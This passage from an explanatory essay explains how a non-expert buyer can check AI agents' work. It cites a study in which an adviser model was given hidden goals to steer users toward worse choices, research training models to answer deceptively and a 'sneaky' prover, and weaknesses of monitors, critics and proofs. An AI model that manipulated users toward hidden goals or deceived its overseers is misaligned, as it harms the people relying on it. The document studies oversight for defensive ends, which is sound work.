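- which of three funds to invest in.

For two of the four decisions, the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash, had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to choose the weaker candidate or a fund with a high broker's fee. For the other two, it just tried to help. The study also compared participants who had a warden with participants who didn't. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model. It could read the conversation but not the adviser's private reasoning, and it couldn't block anything.

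| Situation | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Users who made the choice the hidden goal called for | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Simulated users, in 14 situations | 34.7% | 12.3% |

The warden cut the adviser's success by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four decisions. In the hiring decision it cut success by 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden also interfered with honest advice. Users with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice when the adviser was trying to help. In the hiring conversations, the warden often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. In the file-access conversations, the harm was smaller than it appears, because users typically offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file, instead of refusing.

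A warden's value depends on how often advisers have hidden goals. If one adviser in ten does, then in 100 conversations the warden prevents about 3.5 bad decisions and causes about 7.7. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden helps only when at least a fifth of advisers have hidden goals. If giving in to manipulation is five times as bad as rejecting good advice, the warden helps when at least one in 20 do.

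In the simulations, a warden didn't have to be as capable as the adviser to be useful. The weakest wardens cut the adviser's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and wardens as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens worked better. The simulations are a poor guide to how individual people decide, because any single model that played the user varied too little in its decisions.

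Wachowiak and colleagues tested protection against pressure, not the detection of specialist faults. Their participants could see the candidates' profiles or the funds' chances of success, so a warning could send them back to facts they understood. The clinic manager has no such facts about a module's security. A warden could usefully warn her that the agent is rushing her to approve a change, but both of them may still miss the flaw.

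### Second opinions that match

The manager can also ask two AI reviewers to examine the same module separately, then compare their reports. Patients do something similar when they see a second doctor. Matching diagnoses suggest that both doctors looked properly, because a doctor who didn't look would probably name something else. Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Asher Wolinsky modelled matching diagnoses in 2003 as a check on effort that the customer can't see.

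The check works best when a problem certainly exists and has many possible causes. Suppose the clinic's booking system has crashed and any of 20 components could be responsible. Two careful reviewers who each find the right one 90% of the time will agree in at least 81% of cases. A reviewer who guesses will match a careful one 5% of the time. If reviewing carefully costs a reviewer $150 more than guessing, a bonus of about $200 for a match makes it worthwhile.

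Checking whether two specialists agree works much less well for finding out whether a module has a flaw at all, since most modules don't. If the two each catch 80% of flaws independently and never raise a false alarm, they give the same report on 387 of the 400 modules. If neither opens any files and both report "no fault" throughout, they agree on all 400, so scoring them on agreement would reward carelessness.

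The manager could pay a bonus only when both specialists name the same fault, but that is expensive. A careful specialist would earn the bonus on only 6.4% of modules, so it would have to be about $2,340, and ten times as much if only 1% of modules were flawed. The bonus would also have no effect on a specialist who expected the other to be careless. Planted flaws avoid both problems and need no second reviewer.

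### Scoring systems by how well their answers predict others'

A supplier can use the same kind of comparison to score AI systems in training, and a customer can use it to rank them. Peer prediction is a family of methods for doing this without knowing the right answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

In a presentation, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, how many times does the small circle turn? The answer is 4, because going around a circle adds a turn, but most people divide 3 by 1 and answer 3. The puzzle appeared in an American college entrance exam in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong.

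Now suppose that two systems have to answer the puzzle and also predict each other's answer:

| | Own answer | Prediction of the other's answer |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 3 |
| System B | 3 | 3 |

System A predicted B's answer correctly, but B didn't predict A's. A judge who knows no geometry can conclude from this that A is probably better informed. A system that understands the problem can often predict the common mistake, but one that makes the mistake has no basis for predicting a different answer.

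A dishonest system could exploit this rule. If it scored points for predicting others and for being hard to predict, it could make honest predictions and answer the questions at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore give the prediction to a third model, which they call the expert even though it may be far weaker than the systems it helps to score. The expert first estimates how likely system B is to give the answer it gave. It then reads A's answer and estimates again. A's score is:

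log(probability of B's answer after reading A's) − log(probability of B's answer before)

If A's answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, A scores 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 10%, A scores −0.7. The method repeats this for all pairs of systems and all experts. The expert also gets a score for accurate predictions, although the experiments didn't need to use it.

Qiu and colleagues prove that no system then gains by lying if all the others are honest. The proof assumes that all the systems and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. A second proof allows their beliefs to differ by a limited amount, but requires many systems and experts, drawn at random from the same population. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and the probabilities that different systems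 and experts assign differ by at most the same factor. To keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,470 systems and as many experts. The experiments used a handful, so their results don't follow from the proof.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size. They then retrained the model on pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores, using an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than retraining on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters.

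Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the systems were over 100 times the size of the expert. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert benefits because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on the other systems' answers. They found the same pattern with the question-answering model that Wen and colleagues had trained, whose errors people had more often missed.

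Other results are less favourable:

- On a single question, the score is a noisy guide. With different combinations of models, the honest system scored higher than its deceptive twin on 44 to 81% of questions.
- A larger expert could make the score worse at identifying correct answers. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, while direct judgements by a model of that size gave the best results of any method in the comparison.
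- The method did well in mathematics, physics and biology, but its scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities and misleading in general knowledge.
- When at least half of four systems were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters rewarded the deception. A smaller expert still favoured honesty when half were deceptive, but gave mixed results when three of the four were.

The most serious weakness for the clinic is one that Qiu and colleagues raise in their presentation. If only one system has a piece of information, reporting it doesn't help predict the other systems' answers, so the system gets no reward for it. A security flaw that only the best reviewer can see is information of this kind. A larger and more varied group makes it more likely that another reviewer will also see the flaw, but Qiu and colleagues call this more of a rule of thumb than a solution.

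The scores also only rank critics. The manager might be able to use them to pick the more informative of two critics of the agent's code, but she can't use them to judge whether that critic is good enough. The experiments didn't cover security reviews either.

### AI systems make the same mistakes

All of these arrangements work better if the second system can detect what the agent missed. The leading models' mistakes differ less than one would hope, even though separate companies train most of these models.

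In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But more accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

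Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. What matters is how much more they agree than that:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

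If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

Some of this agreement may be on correct answers. If an exam's answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The questions were also multiple choice, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in code reviews.

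Shared errors affect how AI systems judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate in a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after allowing for their accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one.

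The consequences differ between arrangements:

- An adviser or critic that shares the agent's gap in knowledge will approve the flawed module, perhaps with a convincing explanation.
- In a debate, the system that has to argue against the module may not know about the flaw either. It then has to invent an objection, which the other side can refute.
- Matching opinions become weaker evidence. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 20% of questions with four options. If their errors are independent, about 2% of their matching answers are wrong. If they are both wrong on 12% of questions and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the figure is 9%.
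- Peer prediction can reward a mistake that most of the systems make. Qiu and colleagues obtained similar results with honest and deceptive models from several families, which suggests that the method doesn't merely reward resemblance, but their deceptive models were not all making the same natural error.

Wardens may be less vulnerable. In Wachowiak and colleagues' study of human users, the warden more than halved the adviser's success even though both came from Google. The warden only had to recognise pressure in a conversation, which doesn't require knowledge that the adviser lacks.

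### Choosing a critic that differs from the agent

The manager should start with a critic that comes from a different company than the agent and runs on a different model. She may have to ask which model a product uses, because two products with different names can run on the same one. Critics from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so she should also compare the candidate critics' errors.

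She can do a first comparison without a specialist. She gives the agent and each candidate the same 100 multiple-choice software security questions, taken from a test with a reliable answer key, and counts the errors each candidate shares with the agent.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. This measure suits her purpose.

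Suppose the agent gets 20 of the 100 questions wrong, and the two candidates do as follows:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions wrong | 18 | 22 |
| Wrong on the same questions as the agent | 12 | 6 |
| Same wrong answer as the agent | 10 | 3 |
| Share of shared errors | 10 of 26 (38%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| Agent's errors that the critic gets right | 8 | 14 |

Critic A is slightly more accurate, but critic B is the better choice because it correctly answers 14 of the 20 questions that the agent gets wrong. The last row matters more than the one above it, because a critic that differs from the agent only by being bad at the subject would also share few of the agent's errors.

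An exam doesn't measure how well a critic reads code. If the specialist has already reviewed some of the agent's earlier modules, the manager can give both critics some with confirmed flaws and some that passed, then count the confirmed flaws each critic finds and the false ones it reports. The critics should not see the specialist's findings or the agent's own account of its work, which could lead them to repeat the agent's reasoning. The manager should repeat the comparison when the supplier changes the model behind the agent or a critic.

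## Asking for work that can be checked without expertise

Even with AI critics and debaters, the clinic manager has to weigh arguments about code she can't read. She can instead ask the agent for work in a form that she, or a simple program, can check. How much she can confirm depends on what the agent delivers.

| What the agent delivers | What she or a program can confirm | What still needs a specialist |
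|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer checks | A precisely stated property holds in every case | Whether that property is the one she needs |
| Code that passes tests somebody else wrote | The code gives the right result in the cases tried | Which cases to try |
| An answer split into small steps | The steps simple enough for her are right | The other steps, and whether the steps cover the whole question |
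| Claims with quotations from sources | The source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the source is right, and what the answer leaves out |

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some proofs are too long for experts to check by hand. The mathematician Tom Hales wrote one, about the tightest way to pack spheres, that contained hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees worked on it for years but couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

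Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. An author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Whoever runs the program doesn't have to understand the proof or trust its author.

People also use Lean to verify software. For the clinic, a theorem might be that no request without a valid login returns a patient record. If the proof is sound, this holds for every possible request, including ones nobody thought to test. Before anyone relies on the proof, a programmer can check with one command that it has no placeholder for a missing step and adds no assumptions of its own.

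A specialist still has to check the theorem itself, because it may define "patient record" in a way that leaves out the appointment list or last night's backup. Mathematicians share a large library of definitions in Lean, but someone would have to write the clinic's definitions from scratch. If 20 such theorems covered the main dangers and the specialist charged $200 to examine each one, the manager would pay $4,000 instead of $80,000 to have every module read.

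She can do part of this examination herself by asking about cases, such as whether the theorem allows a receptionist to open test results or a former employee to log in. She can judge whether the answers are what she wants, as long as a programmer works them out from the theorem and not from the agent's description of it. The programmer can also remove the password check from one module and run the proof on the altered code. If Lean still accepts the proof, the theorem doesn't cover that password check. If Lean rejects it, the manager learns less, because a harmless change can also make a proof fail.

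### What mathematicians found in OpenAI's proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced largely by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that proofs in Lean covered about 42% of the main results.

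OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the faults, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

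A successful Lean check doesn't settle the matter either, because the code may prove something other than the paper's main theorem. In November the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. In around 38 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, though an impressive one according to the blog. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a buyer who saw a paper, a file of code and a successful check could easily have assumed that it did.

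The proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has a different problem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

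How much such a mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the written argument, as long as the formal theorem is the right one, but a reader who wants to build on the written argument can't rely on the Lean check. The clinic manager only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but she has to check that the proof covers the code she will install and not an earlier version.

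Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully into formal language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns translating texts in general, so a specialist can still compare one short theorem with what the manager asked for. The result gives the manager a reason to pay for that comparison instead of asking another AI system to check the translation.

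A successful check also doesn't show whether a result is new or important. Experts found that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI release used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, Scientific American reports. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

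### Tests written by somebody else

Most software will come with tests rather than proofs. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that doesn't know patients' medical results are confidential won't protect them or test whether a stranger can open them. So the manager should get the tests from somebody else. The agent shouldn't see all of them beforehand, because it could then write code that handles only the cases they cover.

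She can write some tests herself as plain examples, such as "if two patients book the same slot, the second gets an error message". A programmer or another AI system can turn these into code. She doesn't know which attacks to try, so the specialist has to write the security tests.

Tests have an advantage over an audit because they run on every module. Suppose the specialist spends 40 hours writing attack tests at $100 an hour, the same rate as $200 for a two-hour examination. The tests would cost $4,000, so exposing a single $5,000 flaw would pay for them. For the same money, the specialist could examine 20 modules and would find 1.6 flaws on average. Tests suit mistakes that take the same form in many modules, such as a missing login check. They are much less useful for a flaw that depends on the details of one module.

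Passing many tests doesn't rule out a rare failure that somebody is looking for. A system may correctly handle thousands of requests drawn at random from ordinary use, but an attacker sends unusual requests and may need only one of them to cause a failure.

### Random questions that a false claim is likely to fail

Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her, and a friend says they differ. She puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The friend can always tell if the balls differ, but has to guess if they are identical, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten correct answers give her good evidence of a difference she can't see.

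In an interactive proof, an idea that computer scientists developed in the 1980s, a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict. The verifier has to know in advance how likely a false claim is to fail each question, whatever the prover answers.

The 0.1% is the chance that a false claim is accepted. The chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on what share of all claims are false. If that share is 10% and true claims are always accepted, about 0.01% of accepted claims are false. If it is 99%, about 9% of accepted claims are false.

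The same principle works for some calculations. Multiplying two tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes about a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Freivalds' test checks the answer by combining its columns at random and comparing the result with the same combination worked out from the original tables. Each check takes about three million operations, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time, even if only one of its million numbers is wrong.

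A security flaw in the clinic's order doesn't spread out this way. If one module in 400 is flawed, a specialist who examines a random module will miss the flaw at least 399 times in 400. Random questions work well only when somebody has put the claim in a form where any fault shows up almost everywhere, and nobody has a general way to do that for "this software is secure".

### When the person asking can make mistakes

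The theory normally assumes that the verifier is a computer program that never slips. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in their September 2026 paper, in which a person questions a language model. Their guarantees require that:

- the claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout, so a revised answer needs a new review;
- a false claim passes a correctly performed check with a probability of at most q, however the model adapts its answers;
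- the person performs each check correctly with a probability of at least c, even if the model makes the check as confusing as it can;
- the person rejects the claim after one failed check or when she runs out of time, and accepts it only after a number of passes that she worked out beforehand from q and c.

A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most 1 − c × (1 − q). This limit allows for the worst case, in which every mistake lets the claim through. Multiplying the limits for all the checks gives the greatest possible chance of accepting a false claim, even if one answer influences later ones. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes n checks with a probability of at least cⁿ.

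The table applies this to ten checks with q at one half.

| How often she performs a check correctly | A false claim passes all ten (at most) | A true claim passes all ten (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.10% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.25% | 35% |

A non-expert reviewer's mistakes hardly weaken the protection against false claims, but they can make her reject most of the true ones. Adding checks makes her reject even more true claims, so a review can have too many checks as well as too few.

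Splitting a review into small checks can help when one large check is too difficult. In an example that involves multiplying tables of numbers, Zhang and colleagues aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. A person who repeats the whole multiplication could accept up to 6.2% of false claims because of mistakes. With five small random checks, the person would accept at most 3.3% of false claims and reject at most 9% of true ones. But the researchers assumed the difficulty of each task rather than measuring it. When they halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it also met both targets.

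Random checks can also be inefficient. For example, a conference schedule might have to satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the organiser picks requirements at random and performs 90% of the checks correctly, she needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be better, because it takes only 200 checks and a broken requirement would be missed both times at most 1% of the time.

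A reviewer can pursue a suspicion without giving up the guarantee. Before each question, she tosses a coin to decide whether to use a random check or follow her suspicion. If the random check exposes a false claim half the time, each round exposes it at least a quarter of the time. She then needs about 24 rounds instead of ten to reduce the risk of missing it to 0.1%.

No people took part in the study. In the simulations mentioned earlier, the questioning model chose its own questions, and the chance that they would expose a false answer was unknown. On a very hard exam, one such verifier accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. So an exchange of questions and answers may look like an interactive proof and still provide no protection. Zhang and colleagues also exclude matters of taste, contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on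 every input. The last exclusion covers most of what the clinic manager wants to know about security, unless someone can supply a formal proof.

### Training a model to give checkable answers

A supplier can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In prover-verifier games, one model learns to write solutions and a weaker one learns to judge them. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned from both provers' solutions.

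Zhang and colleagues note that the training also made the helpful prover's solutions easier to check for people with little time. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. So clear writing helps the manager only if the supplier trained the model to be correct as well as convincing, and she can't tell that from how clearly the model writes. The method also needs problems with known answers, which a supplier has for school mathematics but often lacks for the security of new code.

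### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Decomposition divides a question until each part is simple enough to judge. In 2018, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed training AI systems this way, by combining answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, based on a 2019 talk, applies the idea to a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery.

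One expert advises a patient against eye surgery because of possible complications, and another recommends it because it will save money over ten years. The patient can't tell who is right, but she can check an answer to "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?" by reading the posts. With that answer and a similar one about the latest clinical trial, she can judge which expert has the better list of factors. She can then ask how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, and finally what the comparison means for her. Ought, a research organisation, called this method factored evaluation.

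It began testing the method with people who had to judge claims about an article they hadn't read. Each judge could pass a smaller question to a new judge, who saw only that question. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges in a 2020 trial who each saw a single step of an argument could flag some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

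Small errors add up quickly in such a scheme. If 20 judges each get their step right 95% of the time, all 20 are right in only 36% of cases. The manager can have several people judge each step, but this doesn't help if the person who divided the question left something out. In the surgery example, ten Reddit posts may all omit a rare complication. A specialist should therefore examine the list of questions even if other people can answer them.

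### Choosing requirements step by step

Decomposition can also help before the agent starts work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a vague request for a website into a detailed list of requirements. It divides the request into a tree of topics and asks the user to choose from or rank a few options for each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the system revises the rest of the tree to fit the answers.

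The researchers tested it on 37 websites. For each one, a language model wrote a description, based on a real site, of what the user supposedly wanted. Another model played the user, and a third judged how many of those wishes appeared in the final requirements.

| Model that wrote the requirements | No questions to the user | Ordinary conversation | Small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
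| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, which is Gemini's rise from 36 to 55% compared with an ordinary conversation. Gemini scored above 36% when it asked nothing, and the improvement over that result is 19%. The corresponding figure for Claude is about 4%. The method clearly helped GPT-5, but the 54% figure gives too favourable an impression of the other results.

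The system could help the manager describe her booking screens. It would help less with security, because it can only collect wishes the user already has. The descriptions left out low-level technical details, and the score measured agreement with the user's wishes, not whether those wishes were safe. With Claude, 62% of wishes about matters such as speed and reliability, where security would normally belong, were met both with small choices and with no questions. The manager's "don't know" answers would still be useful, because they give her a list of decisions to take to the specialist.

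### Claims with quotations

For reports, advice and research, the manager can ask the agent to support each factual claim with a source, a page number and an exact quotation. A program can then check whether the source exists and contains the quoted words. This check would have exposed the invented book and the invented judicial quotation in the Deloitte report before anyone paid for it. Checking 140 footnotes by hand, at three minutes each, would take a clerk seven hours.

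Comparing each quotation with its claim catches some further errors. If the agent writes that a drug is safe for children and the quoted sentence is about adults, a layperson can see the problem. She may miss it if the sentence is technical or if the source retracts it in the next paragraph. In Deloitte's dispute over Terry Carney's article, for example, the article existed and the question was what it argued. To reduce the risk, she can ask for the whole paragraph and have a specialist read the sources behind the few claims her decision depends on.

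An accurate quotation shows what a source says, but Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a source doesn't establish that it is correct. Checking also can't reveal a source that the agent left out. The experts who found uncredited ideas in OpenAI's mathematics had to know the earlier papers, because checking the existing references would not have led them to those papers.

### Is checking easier than doing?

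All of these methods assume that checking the work is easier than doing it. Leike argues that this is generally true. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming it is much easier if somebody names the line and an input that makes the program fail. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and people can choose a good smartphone without being able to build one. He grants some exceptions, such as signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. But he thinks the principle holds for academic research, including research on making AI systems safe.

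John Wentworth is much more doubtful about buyers without expertise. In the discussion under his essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), he replies that when outsourcing works, it is usually because the buyer could have done the job, is buying a standard product, or only needs something that looks good to other non-experts. He notes that placebos easily fool patients, who are protected because other doctors have some idea of what should work. He also describes how his uncle, who runs a septic business, paid for a simple app to track customers and got a mess.

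Jonathan Paulson objected that companies make iPhones and modern aircraft even though no single person could design one. Another reader replied that a buyer needs only a result that is easy to recognise and a reward large enough to attract people who can achieve it. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for a moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket, but Louis XV couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because there was no standard way to test whether a medicine worked in his time. Wentworth largely accepted this, but added that buyers can verify more as their own understanding improves.

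The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that how easily research can be checked depends on its kind. Checking is easiest when success means raising a number, such as a program's speed. It is also manageable in ordinary science, where experiments or formal proofs can settle disputes. It is hardest in conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting what future AI systems will do, where neither experiments nor proofs help much.

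The mathematical manuscripts partly support Leike. Others could confirm the sign error once someone had located it, and Lean can check a long proof that a person could hardly follow. But his bug example covers only confirming a fault that somebody has already reported, and the manager also needs to know that there are no others. One successful attack shows that a module is insecure, but only a proof can show that it is secure, however many attacks fail. She would then need help with the theorem.

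Wentworth's view fits the 38 theorems better. Someone who knew no mathematics would have seen that Lean accepted the code and had no reason to ask further. It took people who could read both the code and the paper to notice that the main theorem was missing. His remark about standard products also supports buying an approved login component instead of asking the agent to write one. But he goes too far if he means that a buyer must be able to do the work. The colour-blind woman never learns to see the difference between the balls, and a ministry that can't develop a vaccine can still judge one by a properly run trial. An expert had to design those tests, but the buyer can reuse them.

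Carlsmith's distinction explains most of these cases, although it works better for parts of a job than for whole fields. Mathematics is among the easiest kinds of research to check, yet whether a formal theorem captures what a mathematician meant is partly a matter of judgement. For the clinic's order, the manager can time how fast the booking screens load, and a specialist can test the modules against known attacks. But no test can determine how much risk to patients' privacy is acceptable in return for easier access. That decision belongs to the clinic, with the specialist explaining what each option would expose.

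## Combining the checks and deciding whether to delegate

The clinic manager can now choose among tests, a screening program, AI critics and a specialist. How much they catch together depends on which modules each one examines and on whether they miss the same flaws. Once she has estimated that, she can decide whether to give the agent the work.

### In series or side by side

The screen flags 75% of flawed modules, and the specialist recognises 80%. If the specialist examines only what the screen flags, both have to notice a flaw, so with independent errors they catch 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, of flawed modules. If both check every module and the manager acts on either alarm, a flawed module gets through only when both miss it, which happens to 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, of them under the same assumption.

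The table assumes that the screen flags 20% of sound modules and that the specialist wrongly faults 5%.

| Arrangement | Flaws caught, of 40 | Flaws missed | Sound modules sent back, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist sees only flagged modules | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Both check everything, independent errors | 38 | 2 | 86 |
| Both check everything, 15% of flaws invisible to both | 34 | 6 | 86 |

To miss only 5%, the manager has to act on the screen's alarms even when the specialist disagrees. The specialist disagrees with the alarm on 74 modules, only 6 of which are flawed. If she has the agent repair all 74, and one needless repair in 20 introduces a new flaw, she removes six flaws and adds about three new ones. She could instead pay a second specialist $14,800 to examine the 74, but that is worthwhile only if the second catches at least half of the flaws the first missed.

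The last row shows what happens if 15% of the flaws are of a kind that no check detects, such as an opening for an attack that nobody has described yet. The screen still misses 25% of all flaws and the specialist 20%, but they now miss mostly the same flaws. Together they miss 15.6%. A second specialist as good as the first would reduce this to just over 15%, and no number of further checks would bring it below 15%.

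### How alike the checks are

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for cases between full independence and complete overlap. If two checks have miss rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

share that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If the screen's and the specialist's misses have a correlation of 0.5 rather than 0, the chance that both miss a fault rises from 5% to 13.7%. Adding similar reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated: n reviewers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two.

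Failures can be correlated even without a shared supplier or design. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which fits a later theory that some inputs are hard for everyone.

A high correlation doesn't prove that some flaws are invisible. Suppose the difficult 15% are merely hard to find, and each new reviewer has a 20% chance of finding each one. Ten reviewers would then miss only 1.6% of all flaws. The manager can't tell from the correlation between two reviewers whether the remaining flaws are invisible or just hard to find, so he or she should look for a different kind of check before adding more reviewers of the same kind.

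Adding a person to an AI reviewer may help more than adding another model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to tell synthetic images from real ones. Any two models' results correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, but people's results correlated with a model's at only 0.26 to 0.34. If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, both will miss 16% of all flaws when their misses correlate at 0.75, but only 9% when they correlate at 0.3.

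Some AI reviewers do complement each other. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found that two of the best systems had almost unrelated results on citations and numbers. Giving a reviewer the manager's order as well as the code also helps. Without the order, an AI reviewer can only compare the code with itself (*The Specification as Quality Gate*, 2026).

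The manager can measure the joint miss rate without knowing the correlation by running every check on the same 40 planted flaws and counting those that all of them miss. The measured rate will probably be too low, because nobody can plant a kind of flaw that nobody knows about.

The joint miss rate also doesn't measure whether a checker reports what it finds. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate what happens when an internal team reports 60% of its findings and its AI auditor comes from the same model family as the agent and shares nearly all the agent's blind spots. The audit then reveals about 6% of the faults that the agent missed and that the audit could detect at all. They assumed these inputs rather than measuring them, but the example shows why the manager should ask who pays each checker and who could alter the records it uses.

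### When all the evidence rests on one assumption

Several correct pieces of evidence can still lead to a wrong conclusion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about using AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. Its example is ten research papers that each suggest a new system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low, but the papers may all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

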